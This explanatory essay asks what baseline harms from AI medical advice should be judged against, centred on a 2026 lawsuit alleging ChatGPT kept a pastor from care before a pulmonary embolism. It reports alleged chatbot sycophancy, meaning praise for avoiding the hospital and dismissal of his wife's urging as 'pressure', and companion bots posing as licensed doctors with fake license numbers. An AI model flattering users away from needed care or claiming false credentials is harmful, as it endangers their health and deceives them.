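# Against what human baseline should harms from AI advice be judged?

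## The question and the lawsuit that raised it

Millions of people ask AI chatbots for advice about their health, money and legal troubles. When someone follows that advice and comes to harm, anyone judging the chatbot needs a baseline to compare the advice with before calling it harmful, negligent or safe. People disagree about whether to compare the chatbot with a competent professional, with whatever help the person would otherwise have had, or with the safest system a company could have built. The disagreement is sharpest in medicine, because doctors miss serious illnesses too.

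A lawsuit filed on 22 July 2026 raises this question. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, in San Francisco County Superior Court. He alleges that months of medical advice from ChatGPT, running the GPT-4o model, kept him at home and away from doctors until a pulmonary embolism almost killed him. A pulmonary embolism is a blockage in the arteries of the lungs, usually caused by a blood clot that travelled from a leg vein. The main public account of what happened is the complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc*, which his lawyers wrote to win the case. Its claims are allegations, and OpenAI has not yet had to answer them before a jury.

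### What Winters alleges

Winters was in excellent health for most of his life, according to Tech Justice Law, but in 2022 he began to have a series of medical problems. He went from appointment to appointment, and he says several doctors largely dismissed his symptoms and pain. He began reading medical literature online for hours. In 2024 he was finally diagnosed with an overgrowth of bacteria in the small intestine and chronic prostatitis, a lasting inflammation of the prostate.

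Winters started using ChatGPT-4o in June 2024, mostly for geography, politics and the interpretation of Biblical texts. In October he asked why the top of his thigh kept going numb. The reply listed possible causes, explained when to seek medical attention and advised him to consult a healthcare provider. Tech Justice Law alleges that such disclaimers were becoming less common by February 2025. When Winters asked about a blood test for prostate trouble, the chatbot interpreted the result and offered to help him develop a treatment plan, without advising him to see a doctor. In March it gave him a daily dosing schedule for two supplements. His lawyers say that the disclaimers grew rarer as the conversations grew longer and eventually disappeared. "Disappeared" is too strong, because the lawyers also quote replies from June 2025 that mention a neurologist and "a skilled provider".

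The dizzy spells began on the evening of 4 June 2025. Winters typed in his blood pressure readings and asked whether he might have Parkinson's disease or multiple system atrophy, a rare degenerative disease that disturbs both movement and blood pressure. ChatGPT mentioned seeing a neurologist, then ruled conditions in and out and concluded that his vital signs were normal. On Sunday 8 June, five weeks before the embolism, a worse spell forced him to leave the pulpit in the middle of a sermon. Church staff called an emergency crew, who evaluated him in person and told him that his condition appeared stable. He went home, and nothing in Tech Justice Law's complaint suggests that the crew urged him to go to hospital.

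At home he asked ChatGPT again, and it advised him to take it easy. He took leave from the church and spent most of his time in a recliner because he felt faint when he moved around. The chatbot's replies assured him that reclining was the right thing to do and that his nervous system was "recalibrating". They called the problem dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that automatically regulate heart rate and blood pressure. According to one reply, medication might help, but he could most likely recover without it and was already doing "90% of what a dysautonomia-aware clinic would recommend".

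On 10 June, by Tech Justice Law's account, Winters became too dizzy to walk and crawled to the bathroom. Lying on the floor, he photographed the distance to his recliner and asked ChatGPT how to get back. It gave him step-by-step instructions for scooting across the floor, then advised him to recline, drink, breathe and avoid food for about an hour. It did not direct him to medical care. When he later asked what to do if he "crashed" again, it told him to follow the same plan. Over the following weeks, it also approved his taking two antidepressants together, with little warning about side effects. It phrased much of its advice in the language of his faith, telling him he would stand again because he had been "faithful in the recliner". Some of the advice involved movement, and Winters reported feeling better after completing a routine of stretches and breathing exercises from ChatGPT. But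 about two weeks before the embolism, his lawyers say, ChatGPT told him that he was nowhere near the number of episodes that would make his condition serious, and that careful rest in the recliner was protecting his future.

Other people wanted Winters to get help. In June he told the chatbot that members of his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital. The reply praised his choice as "incredibly brave" and described the church members as well-meaning people who did not understand. According to the introduction to Tech Justice Law's complaint, family members also urged him to seek care. His wife is a registered nurse, but the only dated exchange about her advice is from 14 July, the day after the embolism. She wanted him to enter the rehabilitation program his doctors had recommended, and ChatGPT's reply dismissed her view as "pressure". Earlier he had written that he could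 not explain to her what he was going through. It is therefore unclear whether a nurse in the same house was telling him in June to see a doctor, which matters for any guess about what he would have done without the chatbot.

Hours before the emergency, Winters asked about odd twinges and tenderness in his groin. He was told this was very likely minor and "not something dangerous". On the morning of 13 July he had chest pain, palpitations, vomiting and shortness of breath, and called 911. Hospital staff found large clots in both lungs and strain on the right side of his heart. They diagnosed a massive pulmonary embolism, meaning one that blocks enough blood to threaten the whole circulation. According to Tech Justice Law, his doctors concluded that it had developed from lack of mobility. They also thought a series of earlier, smaller embolisms might have caused what had looked like dysautonomia.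 One doctor rejected the dysautonomia diagnosis outright in a note, describing it as "self-diagnosed from the internet".

### The claims, and where the case stands

Winters makes eight claims. Two allege that OpenAI designed its product defectively, and two that it failed to warn of the product's dangers. Each pair has one claim under strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, and one under negligence. The other four allege unlicensed practice of medicine, unfair business practices, invasion of privacy, and carelessness by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in personally taking over safety work before the model's release. Tech Justice Law asks for damages and for an order making ChatGPT end conversations when a user needs immediate medical help and refuse requests for diagnosis or treatment. It also asks the court to have GPT-4o destroyed and to pause OpenAI's consumer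 health products until independent auditors find them safe. Parts of the complaint look like text from other lawsuits. For example, one paragraph on defective design faults the chatbot for encouraging "delusional and conspiratorial convictions", which nobody says happened to Winters.

OpenAI's short public response, reported in CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, is that its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals. This explains what the product is for, but doesn't address how good its advice has to be when people use it for medical questions anyway. Tech Justice Law cites OpenAI's own figure that more than 230 million people a week do so.

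The case has moved little since. California's courts run a joint proceeding for lawsuits over GPT-4o, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, because the suits share questions of law and fact (Tech Justice Law, *Case Update*). The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *AI in Health Care*, reports that the San Francisco court has added Winters's suit to it. That is the only report of the transfer, and the firm's summary gets at least one date wrong, placing the dysautonomia diagnosis in 2024, a year early. But the transfer is plausible, because many suits by the same lawyers are already there, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The joint proceeding focuses mostly on a different kind of harm. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) describes it as litigation over suicide and self-harm, and the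 latest step it reports is Judge Ethan Schulman's approval in August of the plaintiffs' lead lawyers. Searches found no formal answer from OpenAI, no motion and no ruling specific to Winters, though the docket could contain one that has not been reported.

### Wachter's question and the three baselines

The week the lawsuit was filed, the physician Robert Wachter wrote in his newsletter essay *ChatGPT Health* that it was possibly the first to allege a misdiagnosis by AI. He did not think it a clean example, because the symptoms were non-specific and he found the claim that reclining caused the clots clinically dubious. The case looked to him less like a diagnostic error than like a chatbot telling an emotionally invested man what he wanted to hear. But he expected that even good tools would sometimes fail, and asked whether people should then judge them against a good physician, a great physician,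 perfection, or no physician at all. His short answer was to judge them against the alternative that patients actually have. Wachter disclosed that OpenAI had shown possible interest in supporting a documentary he was pitching, and that he sits on the board of a malpractice insurer.

Two of Wachter's four options closely match positions that people hold. His "good physician" is the **competent-professional baseline**, which is what a reasonably careful, qualified professional would have advised in the same situation. Lawyers call the level of care this requires the standard of care. It sets what doctors should do, so a doctor can do what most colleagues do and still fall short of it. Matthew Bergman, one of Winters's lawyers, applied this baseline in Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, arguing that a physician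 who gave the same advice would be guilty of malpractice. Wachter takes a milder view of the symptoms. He considers none of them a red flag, but guesses that a doctor who heard about them would have asked Winters to come in at least once.

"No physician at all" is one version of the **realistic-alternative baseline**, which is what would probably have happened if the person had not used the AI. For many people the alternative is nothing, or a search engine. It is hard to say what Winters would have done. He had doctors but felt that they had brushed him off. He also had church members who wanted him in hospital and a wife with medical training. The chatbot left him much worse off if he would otherwise have listened to them, but perhaps not if he would have stayed in the recliner reading medical websites. His lawyers clearly believe he would have listened, and they allege that ChatGPT displaced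 the family and friends who might have contradicted him.

No one can build a perfect system, and the law doesn't require human doctors to be great physicians. A more defensible demanding standard, missing from Wachter's list, is the **best-available-system baseline**, which is what the safest AI system that a company could reasonably have built or deployed at the time would have advised. Tech Justice Law relies on this baseline in arguing that safer designs were feasible, since OpenAI already had technology that made ChatGPT refuse requests for copyrighted song lyrics and could have used something similar in a medical crisis. Winters's conversations took place in 2024 and 2025, so the fair comparison is with what OpenAI or a competitor could have offered then. A model from late 2026 would be too high a standard.

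### Leaving something out and doing something wrong

Medical advice can fail by omission, when it leaves out a recommendation the person needs, or by commission, when it recommends something harmful. Winters alleges both. The instructions for getting back to the recliner on 10 June are an omission because they didn't mention a doctor, and the plan for the next "crash" is also an omission. The encouragement to stay reclined is an error of commission if his doctors are right that immobility produced the clots. So is the approval of the two antidepressants, whether or not it hurt him. Discouraging care is partly both. When the chatbot praised him for staying away from the hospital, it failed to recommend care he needed and also worked against people who were recommending it.

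The distinction matters because an omission can count against a chatbot under one baseline but not the other. Suppose a chatbot fails to mention the emergency room to someone who would otherwise have asked nobody. It has done much worse than a competent doctor would have, but the person is no worse off than they would realistically have been without it. Harmful instructions count against the chatbot under both baselines, and so does an omission when the person would otherwise have gotten better advice from someone else.

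The allegations also contain two accounts of the clots. In one, weeks in the recliner caused them, so the advice to rest led to the injury. In the other, small clots were already causing the dizziness in June, and ChatGPT's error was failing to recognize them. Winters leans toward the second account in Tech Justice Law's press release, where he says he had serious symptoms of an embolism for six weeks. Both may be true, since rest could have made existing clots worse. But if the second is true, the emergency crew of 8 June may have missed the same illness that ChatGPT missed, and it is not unusual for pulmonary embolism to be missed.

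### Blame for one injury and the risk of a system

Who is to blame for an injury is a separate question from how risky a system is overall, and a good answer to one can be a poor answer to the other. Blame depends on whether somebody fell short of what they owed Winters and whether that caused his embolism. To measure the system's risk, we would compare how often its advice leads to harm across all users with how often people would come to harm under the chosen baseline.

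A chatbot can be much safer than doctors overall and still miss an illness that a doctor would have caught. Suppose 1,000 people have a dangerous illness, which doctors would miss in 100 of them and a chatbot would miss in 50. If doctors would also have missed 30 of those 50, moving everyone from doctors to the chatbot spares 70 people a missed diagnosis but causes one for 20 others. Each of those 20 can truthfully claim that a doctor would have caught the illness. A system can also be worse than doctors overall even though a given user would have fared no better with a doctor.

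Winters's suit seeks damages for what happened to him and, because of the risk to the public, a pause on OpenAI's health products. The pause would cover ChatGPT Health, a newer service that he was not using when he fell ill. Tech Justice Law alleges that the service rests on the same underlying architecture as ChatGPT-4o. Wachter, who tried it, reports that it runs on the later GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models, which he considers more trustworthy and less likely to flatter. If Wachter is right, what happened to Winters in the summer of 2025 is weak evidence about ChatGPT Health.

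The three baselines differ on five points. How often human clinicians miss a diagnosis matters a great deal to someone who compares AI with the care people actually get, and less to someone who holds both doctors and machines to a norm. Giving AI and humans the same test shows whether AI falls short of professionals, but not whether it helps a person who has no professional to ask. Whether the harm would have happened anyway is nearly all that matters under the realistic-alternative baseline, while under the other two, advice can be unacceptable even if it made no difference. When better advice would have improved a patient's odds without making recovery likely, people disagree over whether the lost chance is itself a harm that someone should compensate. Finally, one well-documented case may be enough to establish fault toward one person, but judging whether a system is safer than its alternatives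 also requires counting the people it helped.

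## The case for judging by a competent professional

If the messages his lawyers quote are accurate, ChatGPT diagnosed Winters and drew up a plan for his recovery, whereas a medical textbook gives every reader the same information. On 22 June 2025, according to Tech Justice Law, it recommended Lexapro over other antidepressants, and at another point it specified when he should take hydroxyzine, a sedating antihistamine. This is a clinician's work, and people who favor the competent-professional baseline argue that whoever takes it on owes the patient what a clinician owes, even if software does it.

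In Social Media Victims Law Center's *Pastor Sues After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, Winters's lawyer Matthew Bergman said that ChatGPT "acted like a medical authority while having none of the responsibility". But the lawyers apply a doctor's standard mainly through licensing law, which some state officials are also using against chatbots. In the claim that OpenAI negligently failed to warn users, they instead compare it with "a reasonably prudent technology company", which they say would have prominently warned people not to substitute ChatGPT for professional advice.

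### The standard of care is not an average

Someone who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and harmed them as a result. The standard of care determines what counts as falling short. For American doctors, it is roughly the care that a competent physician in the same specialty would provide with the resources available, according to a chapter on liability in the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (2024), edited by Solaiman and Cohen.

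The standard applies to what the doctor did, and a bad result doesn't prove that the doctor did anything wrong. The chapter illustrates this with a migraine patient who could take either the usual drug or a newer one that doctors discourage for migraine because of its side effects. A doctor who prescribes the usual drug typically won't be liable, even if it fails and the newer one would have worked. A doctor who prescribes the newer drug and injures the patient probably will be, even if an AI system recommended it.

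An average error rate can't settle whether a particular mistake was negligent. Suppose doctors miss a disease in 100 of every 1,000 people who have it. In 70 of those cases, the symptoms pointed to something harmless, and any careful doctor would have sent the patient home. In the other 30, the doctor ignored an abnormal result or didn't ask an obvious question. The miss rate is 10 percent, but a court has to determine which group a particular patient belongs to. A patient can't prove negligence just by showing that a doctor missed the disease, since most of these misses were not negligent. A doctor in the second group also can't escape blame by pointing out that colleagues miss one case in ten. Similarly, if a chatbot tells someone who describes crushing chest pain to lie down, a miss rate of only 5 percent doesn't excuse that advice.

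Winters's lawyers may therefore not need to show that a competent doctor would have diagnosed an embolism in June. If Wachter's guess is right and a doctor would have asked to see Winters at least once, the failure was in not sending him to be examined, even if the examination would have found nothing.

### When everyone is careless

An average can't excuse a mistake, and two American judgments held that a custom doesn't necessarily excuse one either, though it seems hard to call a doctor careless for doing what nearly all doctors do. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) concerned two tugs that lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in 1928. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, which would have picked up the storm warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

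In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State applied similar reasoning to doctors. Barbara Helling had seen her ophthalmologists for years before they tested her for glaucoma, a disease in which pressure inside the eye can destroy sight. By then she was 32 and had permanently lost much of her vision. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them has the disease. Skipping the test harmed Helling but would have harmed very few other patients under 40. The court still found the doctors negligent, because the pressure test was cheap, simple and harmless.

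*Helling* is unusual because courts generally let the medical profession set its own standard. The chapter in the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* predicts that they will keep relying on expert witnesses about what competent doctors actually do. Many courts also protect a doctor who follows the practice of a "respectable minority" of colleagues, even if that practice is outdated. So the two cases show that common practice is not always a defense, but they don't allow judges to overrule doctors whenever they disagree. The cases are more useful against an AI company, which doesn't have a long-established profession behind it. If OpenAI argued that every chatbot in 2025 gave similar advice, *The T.J. Hooper* would be an obvious reply.

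The standard of care may also change to include consulting AI as doctors come to rely on it. People would then be comparing chatbots with professionals who use them. The chapter describes an experiment in which Kevin Tobia and two colleagues gave 2,000 people stories about injured patients and asked them to judge the doctors. Participants generally thought that a doctor who followed an AI system's unusual recommendation had acted reasonably, although existing law would probably hold that doctor liable. Jurors hear expert evidence that these participants didn't, so the result is only weak evidence of where the law might go.

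### Disclaimers and the missing examination

OpenAI responds that ChatGPT "is not a doctor", and its terms of service are similar, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice*. A small label in ChatGPT warned that it could make mistakes. On 29 October 2025, three months after the embolism, OpenAI changed its usage policy to forbid users from getting personalized medical advice from its products without a licensed professional's involvement. According to Tech Justice Law, the earlier policy had only forbidden them from using ChatGPT to give such advice to others.

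A disclaimer is a weak defense when the product goes on to do what the disclaimer rules out. If a man tells his customers that he isn't a doctor and then diagnoses them and plans their treatment, they are still getting a diagnosis and a treatment plan. OpenAI also invites people to upload their health records to ChatGPT Health, which makes it harder to describe medical use as misuse. Disclaimers can still affect how far it is reasonable to rely on an answer. A clear instruction to see a doctor, given alongside the advice, does part of what a competent doctor would do, and much more than a sentence in the terms of service. Winters's lawyers say he repeatedly asked whether ChatGPT was certain that he didn't need professional help, and a warning would have mattered most at those moments.

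A doctor's standard can also fairly be applied to a chatbot that can't listen to a patient's lungs or order a scan, because the standard already allows for the resources available. A doctor on the telephone can't do those things either, and a competent one who hears that the caller is too dizzy to walk will send the caller to someone who can. A chatbot likewise has less of a duty to identify the disease and more of a duty to refer the patient to someone who can examine them.

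### Practicing medicine without a license

In his fifth claim, Winters uses licensing law to hold OpenAI to a professional's obligations without first having to persuade a court that it was in effect his doctor. He begins with the California Code's *Business and Professions Code Section 2052* (2024), which makes it a crime to diagnose, treat or prescribe for an illness without a valid certificate, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, imprisonment or both. Claiming to practice medicine without a certificate is also an offense. A disclaimer might answer that charge, but not a charge of diagnosing or treating people, which requires no such claim.

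The law applies to any "person", which includes corporations under the California Code's *Business and Professions Code Section 2030-2041* (2010), so a company can break it. Whether a company diagnoses someone when its software generates a diagnosis is a harder question, and the court in Winters's case has not yet ruled on it.

The next step turns a crime into evidence of carelessness. Lawyers call this negligence per se. Under the California Code's *Evidence Code section 669*, a court presumes that a defendant failed to take due care if four things are true:

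- The defendant violated a statute, ordinance or regulation.
- The violation caused the injury.
- The injury was of a kind that the law was meant to prevent.
- The injured person belonged to the group that the law was meant to protect.

Winters's lawyers argue that all four hold, because the licensing law exists to protect patients from unqualified treatment. If they do, California's *Evidence Code* would let OpenAI rebut the presumption by proving that it did what a person of ordinary prudence who wanted to obey the law would have done. That would be difficult, because a chatbot can't get a medical license, so the obvious way to obey is for it not to diagnose anyone.

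The lawyers write as though the presumption already applied, but they still have to prove the facts behind it. According to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 419. Presumption of Negligence per se (Causation Only at Issue)* (2003), one of the state's standard jury instructions, the jury or judge hearing the evidence usually decides whether a violation occurred. Causation is another obstacle, because the violation would have been the same if ChatGPT's advice had been excellent, so the missing license can't by itself explain the embolism. Winters would presumably have to show that a licensed doctor would have advised him better, so the court would again have to compare ChatGPT with a competent professional. If the presumption fails, he can still try to prove negligence in the ordinary way, according to the companion instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 418.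 Presumption of Negligence per se*.

His lawyers also rely on section 4999.9 of the same code, which fits the case poorly. The governor approved it in October 2025 as part of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), and by the lawyers' own account it took effect in January 2026, about six months after Winters's embolism in July 2025. The section prohibits AI systems from using words that imply that a licensed "natural person" is providing the advice, but ChatGPT does not claim to be a human doctor in any of the replies the lawyers quote. They argue instead that its confident tone implied a professional's expertise. Licensing boards enforce the section, and whether a private plaintiff can also use it to establish a presumption of negligence is untested in this case.

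The lawyers also made a drafting mistake. California exempts some unlicensed practitioners from section 2052, and their explanation of why OpenAI doesn't qualify is, read literally, that OpenAI did *not* willfully diagnose and treat anyone in a way that risked serious harm. Winters alleges the opposite. They can probably correct this, but it is one more reason to treat the licensing claim as a rough version of an argument that other plaintiffs may make better.

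### Posing as a doctor and acting as one

In a simpler case, Pennsylvania sued the company behind Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, on 1 May 2026. An investigator for the state had searched the site for "psychiatry" and chosen a character called Emilie, described as a doctor of psychiatry. The investigator reported feeling sad, empty and tired. Emilie mentioned depression, offered to book an assessment and, when asked whether she could assess the need for medication, replied: "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." She then claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid license number. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026).

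The state wants a court order to stop such characters from posing as licensed professionals, and Governor Shapiro's administration calls the suit the first of its kind announced by a governor. No ruling has been reported. Under Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act, the state doesn't have to show that the conduct injured anyone, and its main evidence is Emilie's false credentials. A victory would therefore establish little about how good a chatbot's medical advice must be, because Character.AI could stop its characters from claiming licenses and still let them give terrible advice.

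White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose*, found that bots on five other companion and role-playing sites also gave a reporter false Pennsylvania license numbers. On some of these sites, the reporter had to create the doctor character by writing a description, so those bots were partly playing an assigned role.

Winters's complaint is different, because he knew he was using ChatGPT. A pending New York bill, S7263, would cover cases like his more directly. According to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, it would let people sue a chatbot's owner or operator for damages caused by a "substantive" answer that would count as unlicensed practice if a human gave it, and telling users they were talking to a machine would be no defense. The bill's sponsor describes a narrower aim in *NY State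 Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (Gonzalez, 2026), arguing that a chatbot claiming a medical license should face the same standard as a person who impersonates a doctor.

The Business Council (2026), a New York employers' group, objects that the bill would also cover chatbots that never claimed credentials and openly identified themselves as AI. That is a fair description of the text, but anyone who thinks acting as a doctor creates a doctor's obligations should want the bill to cover them. Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* raises a more serious objection, that courts would have to guess where lawful information ends and unlicensed practice begins. In *AI No. 1 Memo in Support S7263 A6545* (2026), a New York State Bar Association committee supports the bill but wants changes, including a conspicuous notice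 that the user is dealing with AI. The bill went to the Senate Rules Committee in June 2026 and was still there at the last update in LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025).

Lawmakers have gone further on mental health. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. These bans apply regardless of how the chatbot's advice compares with a therapist's.

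### What was owed to this patient

Licensing laws protect the public in general, but the moral argument for the professional baseline is about the individual patient. Suppose a surgeon who has saved hundreds of lives carelessly leaves a sponge inside someone. The lives saved don't repair this patient's injury or excuse the carelessness. The surgeon owed care to each patient separately and failed to give it to this one.

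The same reasoning applies to the earlier example of a chatbot that spared 70 people a missed diagnosis and caused one for 20 others. The benefit to the 70 is a good reason to offer the chatbot, but it doesn't excuse careless advice to any of the 20. Some of the 20 may have no complaint, however, because their doctors would have caught the illness only through luck or exceptional skill, which competent care doesn't require.

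A defender of AI companies might reply that a company can't treat its users one at a time, as a surgeon does. It sets one policy for millions of people, and whatever it chooses, some will do worse than they would have under another policy. If the chatbot improves everyone's chances, each user had good reason to accept it in advance, including the ones it later failed. This is a serious argument for allowing the chatbot, but it doesn't show that users gave up their claim to reasonable care. People go to hospitals because their chances are better there, and they accept that hospitals make mistakes, but they don't agree to be treated carelessly. The argument from what each patient is owed is also limited, because it deals with blame, and a regulator deciding whether to allow a chatbot has to weigh its overall risk as well.

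The strongest objection to the professional baseline is that it could reduce access to advice. A company that faces a doctor's liability for every medical answer may stop giving such answers, and some of its users have no doctor. Winters's lawyers want the court to order refusals that would come close to this. But a competent doctor would discuss a numb thigh, explaining the likely causes and when to worry, much as ChatGPT did when Winters asked about his in October 2024.

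The demand that chatbots refuse to answer comes from licensing law, under which a diagnosis by an unlicensed adviser is illegal even when it is right. Someone could reject that demand and still hold chatbots to the standard of care, by asking them to answer as a careful doctor would and to send people for help when their symptoms warrant it. Even then, fear of lawsuits would probably lead companies to refuse some questions a careful doctor would answer, and people with nobody else to ask would lose the most.

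## The case for judging by what the person would otherwise have had

Supporters of the realistic-alternative baseline start with people who have no doctor to ask. Wachter quotes a favorite line of Joe Biden's, "Don't compare me to the Almighty, compare me to the alternative." He says in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) that chatbots' advice is "substantially better than nothing" and better than a second cousin's, though he doesn't consider it a replacement for a doctor.

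Wachter compares medical AI with driverless cars. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without causing a human death, he writes, so a ride in one is clearly safer than a similar ride with a human driver. The alternative to a Waymo ride is easy to identify, since the passenger would usually have traveled the same streets in another car. But nobody keeps comparable records of what chatbot users would otherwise have done, or of what happened to them afterward.

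OpenAI makes a similar case in *Keeping Patients First* (2026), a set of policy proposals that describes care as "far away, unavailable after hours, or difficult to navigate" for many ChatGPT users. The company concedes that AI won't reopen a closed hospital, but says it can help people interpret information and "navigate gaps in access". It also wants human practitioners to remain "ultimately responsible" for diagnosis and treatment. These positions are hard to reconcile, because someone who asks ChatGPT for lack of a practitioner has no practitioner to hold responsible.

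### Adding up the harm

The argument can be put as a sum. For each user *i*, let *aᵢ* be the expected harm if the person gets the chatbot's advice, and *nᵢ* the expected harm if they don't. Expected harm is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. The advice is harmful on balance only if

Σ*aᵢ* > Σ*nᵢ*

where each sum runs over all users. A chatbot can therefore injure many people and still pass, provided that more harm would have happened without it. The harm on both sides includes needless treatment and expense as well as missed illness.

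The judgment depends on *nᵢ*, which nobody observes. It may be the harm from getting no advice, but a person without ChatGPT might instead ask a doctor, a relative or another chatbot. They might also use a search engine, and many of those now put an AI-generated summary above the results. We'd have to compare one company's product with a world that still contains its competitors, but medical chatbots in general with a world that has none.

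### Who lacks an alternative, and who skips care

American surveys suggest that most people who ask chatbots about their health could also ask a clinician. KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32 percent had used AI for health information in the past year. Wanting quick information was a major reason for 65 percent of these users. Only 19 percent gave being unable to afford a provider as a major reason, and 18 percent gave having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment. Among users under 30, 38 percent gave that last reason.

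*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, similarly found that 48 percent of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 28 percent of lower-income adults. So the typical user has not been shut out of the health system, though many people have. *Health-Related Generative AI Use Alongside and Beyond Professional Care*, a study of Reddit posts, quotes one user who wrote, "I don't have access to any other form of mental healthcare."

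The best figures on skipped care come from West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of* (2026), which describes a survey of 5,660 adults that West Health ran with Gallup in late 2025. Of those who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 84 percent still saw a provider, but 14 percent said the AI's advice had led them not to see a provider they would otherwise have seen. About as many had turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a visit (14 percent) or couldn't reach a provider (16 percent).

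West Health estimates that about 14 million adults skipped visits, and Gallup repeats the number. This is hard to reconcile with their estimate that 66 million adults have ever used AI for health, since 14 percent of 66 million is about 9 million. The 14 percent figure is safer to use, but it still relies on people's guesses about what they would have done, and some of the skipped visits may have been unnecessary.

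KFF asked a looser question and got larger numbers. Among people who had used AI for physical health, 42 percent didn't follow up with a doctor, and among those who had used it for mental health, 58 percent didn't follow up with a professional. Many of them may never have planned to, since someone who wants a cholesterol result explained doesn't necessarily need an appointment.

Chatbots also send people to doctors. Alateeq, Alruhaimi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 403 people in Saudi Arabia who had used AI for health (*Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence*). About 22 percent had postponed a visit because the AI reassured them, and 25 percent had sought care because it told them to. The researchers recruited through social media and got an unusually educated group, so the percentages may not hold for Saudis in general. But an estimate of harm that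 counted only the postponed visits would leave out the similar share of people who sought care because of the AI.

### One chatbot and two groups of users

The same chatbot can help some users and hurt others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two groups of users have symptoms that might be serious. People in the first group can't get care. Without the chatbot, 100 in every 1,000 of them would come to serious harm, but it persuades some to find emergency help, and the number falls to 70. People in the second group have a doctor they would have seen promptly, and only 20 in every 1,000 would have come to serious harm. The chatbot reassures some of them into waiting, and the number rises to 40.

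The total for 1,000 users depends on how many belong to each group:

| Users with no access to care | Users who delay available care | Come to harm without the chatbot | Come to harm with the chatbot | Effect of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 200 | 84 | 64 | 20 fewer |
| 500 | 500 | 60 | 55 | 5 fewer |
| 200 | 800 | 36 | 46 | 10 more |

The chatbot breaks even when 400 of the 1,000 users have no access to care. Below that number, the same chatbot does more harm than good. When 800 of the users have doctors, 46 people come to harm, the lowest figure in that column, because those 800 were fairly safe to begin with. A company that published only its rate of bad outcomes could therefore make the chatbot look most successful where it does more harm than good.

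People who see their doctor regardless of what the chatbot tells them don't affect the total. West Health's figures roughly suggest that the two remaining groups are about equal in size, in which case the invented numbers give fewer injuries with the chatbot than without it. But if delay raised the second group's harm to 60 in 1,000 instead of 40, there would be five more injuries with the chatbot than without it. We can't work out the real total because the surveys measure how many people skip care and how many can't get it, but not how much harm either group suffers or avoids.

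A company can also change the mix of people who rely on its chatbot's advice. The chatbot could ask whether users have a doctor and send those who do to that doctor. It could tell all users, with or without a doctor, when their symptoms need an examination.

### When the alternative was a hospital

Winters had an alternative, because members of his church wanted him in hospital. If he would have listened to them, it doesn't help OpenAI that other users have no doctor. That affects the overall effect of the advice across all users, but not the care that was available to him.

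His case does show that it can be hard to tell whether someone has access to care. Winters felt that his doctors had dismissed him, and 21 percent of the recent users in West Health's survey gave a similar experience as a reason for turning to AI. A patient like this has a doctor but may still not go. A chatbot could help such a patient a great deal by telling them to go back and insist, but if it agrees that doctors don't understand, it could remove the last chance of a visit.

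The alternative also varies with the symptom. Adam Rodman, a hospital physician at Harvard Medical School who studies AI, told Riddle that he discourages people from using it to judge emergencies but recommends it before or after a doctor's appointment. Wachter likewise tells readers with new chest pain, new shortness of breath or weakness on one side to put down the phone and get help immediately. Even someone with no regular doctor may be able to call an ambulance for these symptoms, so AI advice about them should not be judged against having no help at all.

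### When people stop seeing doctors

Using a chatbot may change what a person would otherwise have. Imagine a woman in the second group of the example who gets used to asking ChatGPT and eventually gives up her doctor. Her risk was 20 in 1,000 before she had a chatbot and 40 when she used it to put off visits. Now she has no doctor, so she faces the first group's risks, which are 70 with the chatbot and 100 without. The chatbot lowers her risk by 30 in 1,000 compared with her new alternative, but her risk is 50 higher than it was with the care she used to have.

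A KFF poll found that 21 percent of adults under 30 had asked AI about their physical health in the past year and then not followed up with a doctor, about twice the share among older adults. The poll doesn't show whether chatbots keep young people from finding a doctor or serve those who never had one.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Dynamics of AI Trust and Health Care Delays Among Adults*, tried to model how such habits develop. They surveyed 2,460 adults in China, recruited mostly online, and 11.6 percent said ChatGPT's advice had at some point made them postpone or cancel care. The odds were about 40 percent higher among people with a chronic disease, for whom a missed visit may matter more. The researchers then simulated people who started with the respondents' levels of trust and influenced one another for 14 simulated days. In the simulation, trust fell and the share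 delaying care dropped from 10.6 to 9.5 percent.

Cai and colleagues programmed the simulated people to lose trust after delaying care, so this does not show that the problem corrects itself. Most unusual symptoms go away on their own, as Wachter notes, so real people who delay care on a chatbot's advice will usually get better and may well trust it more the next time.

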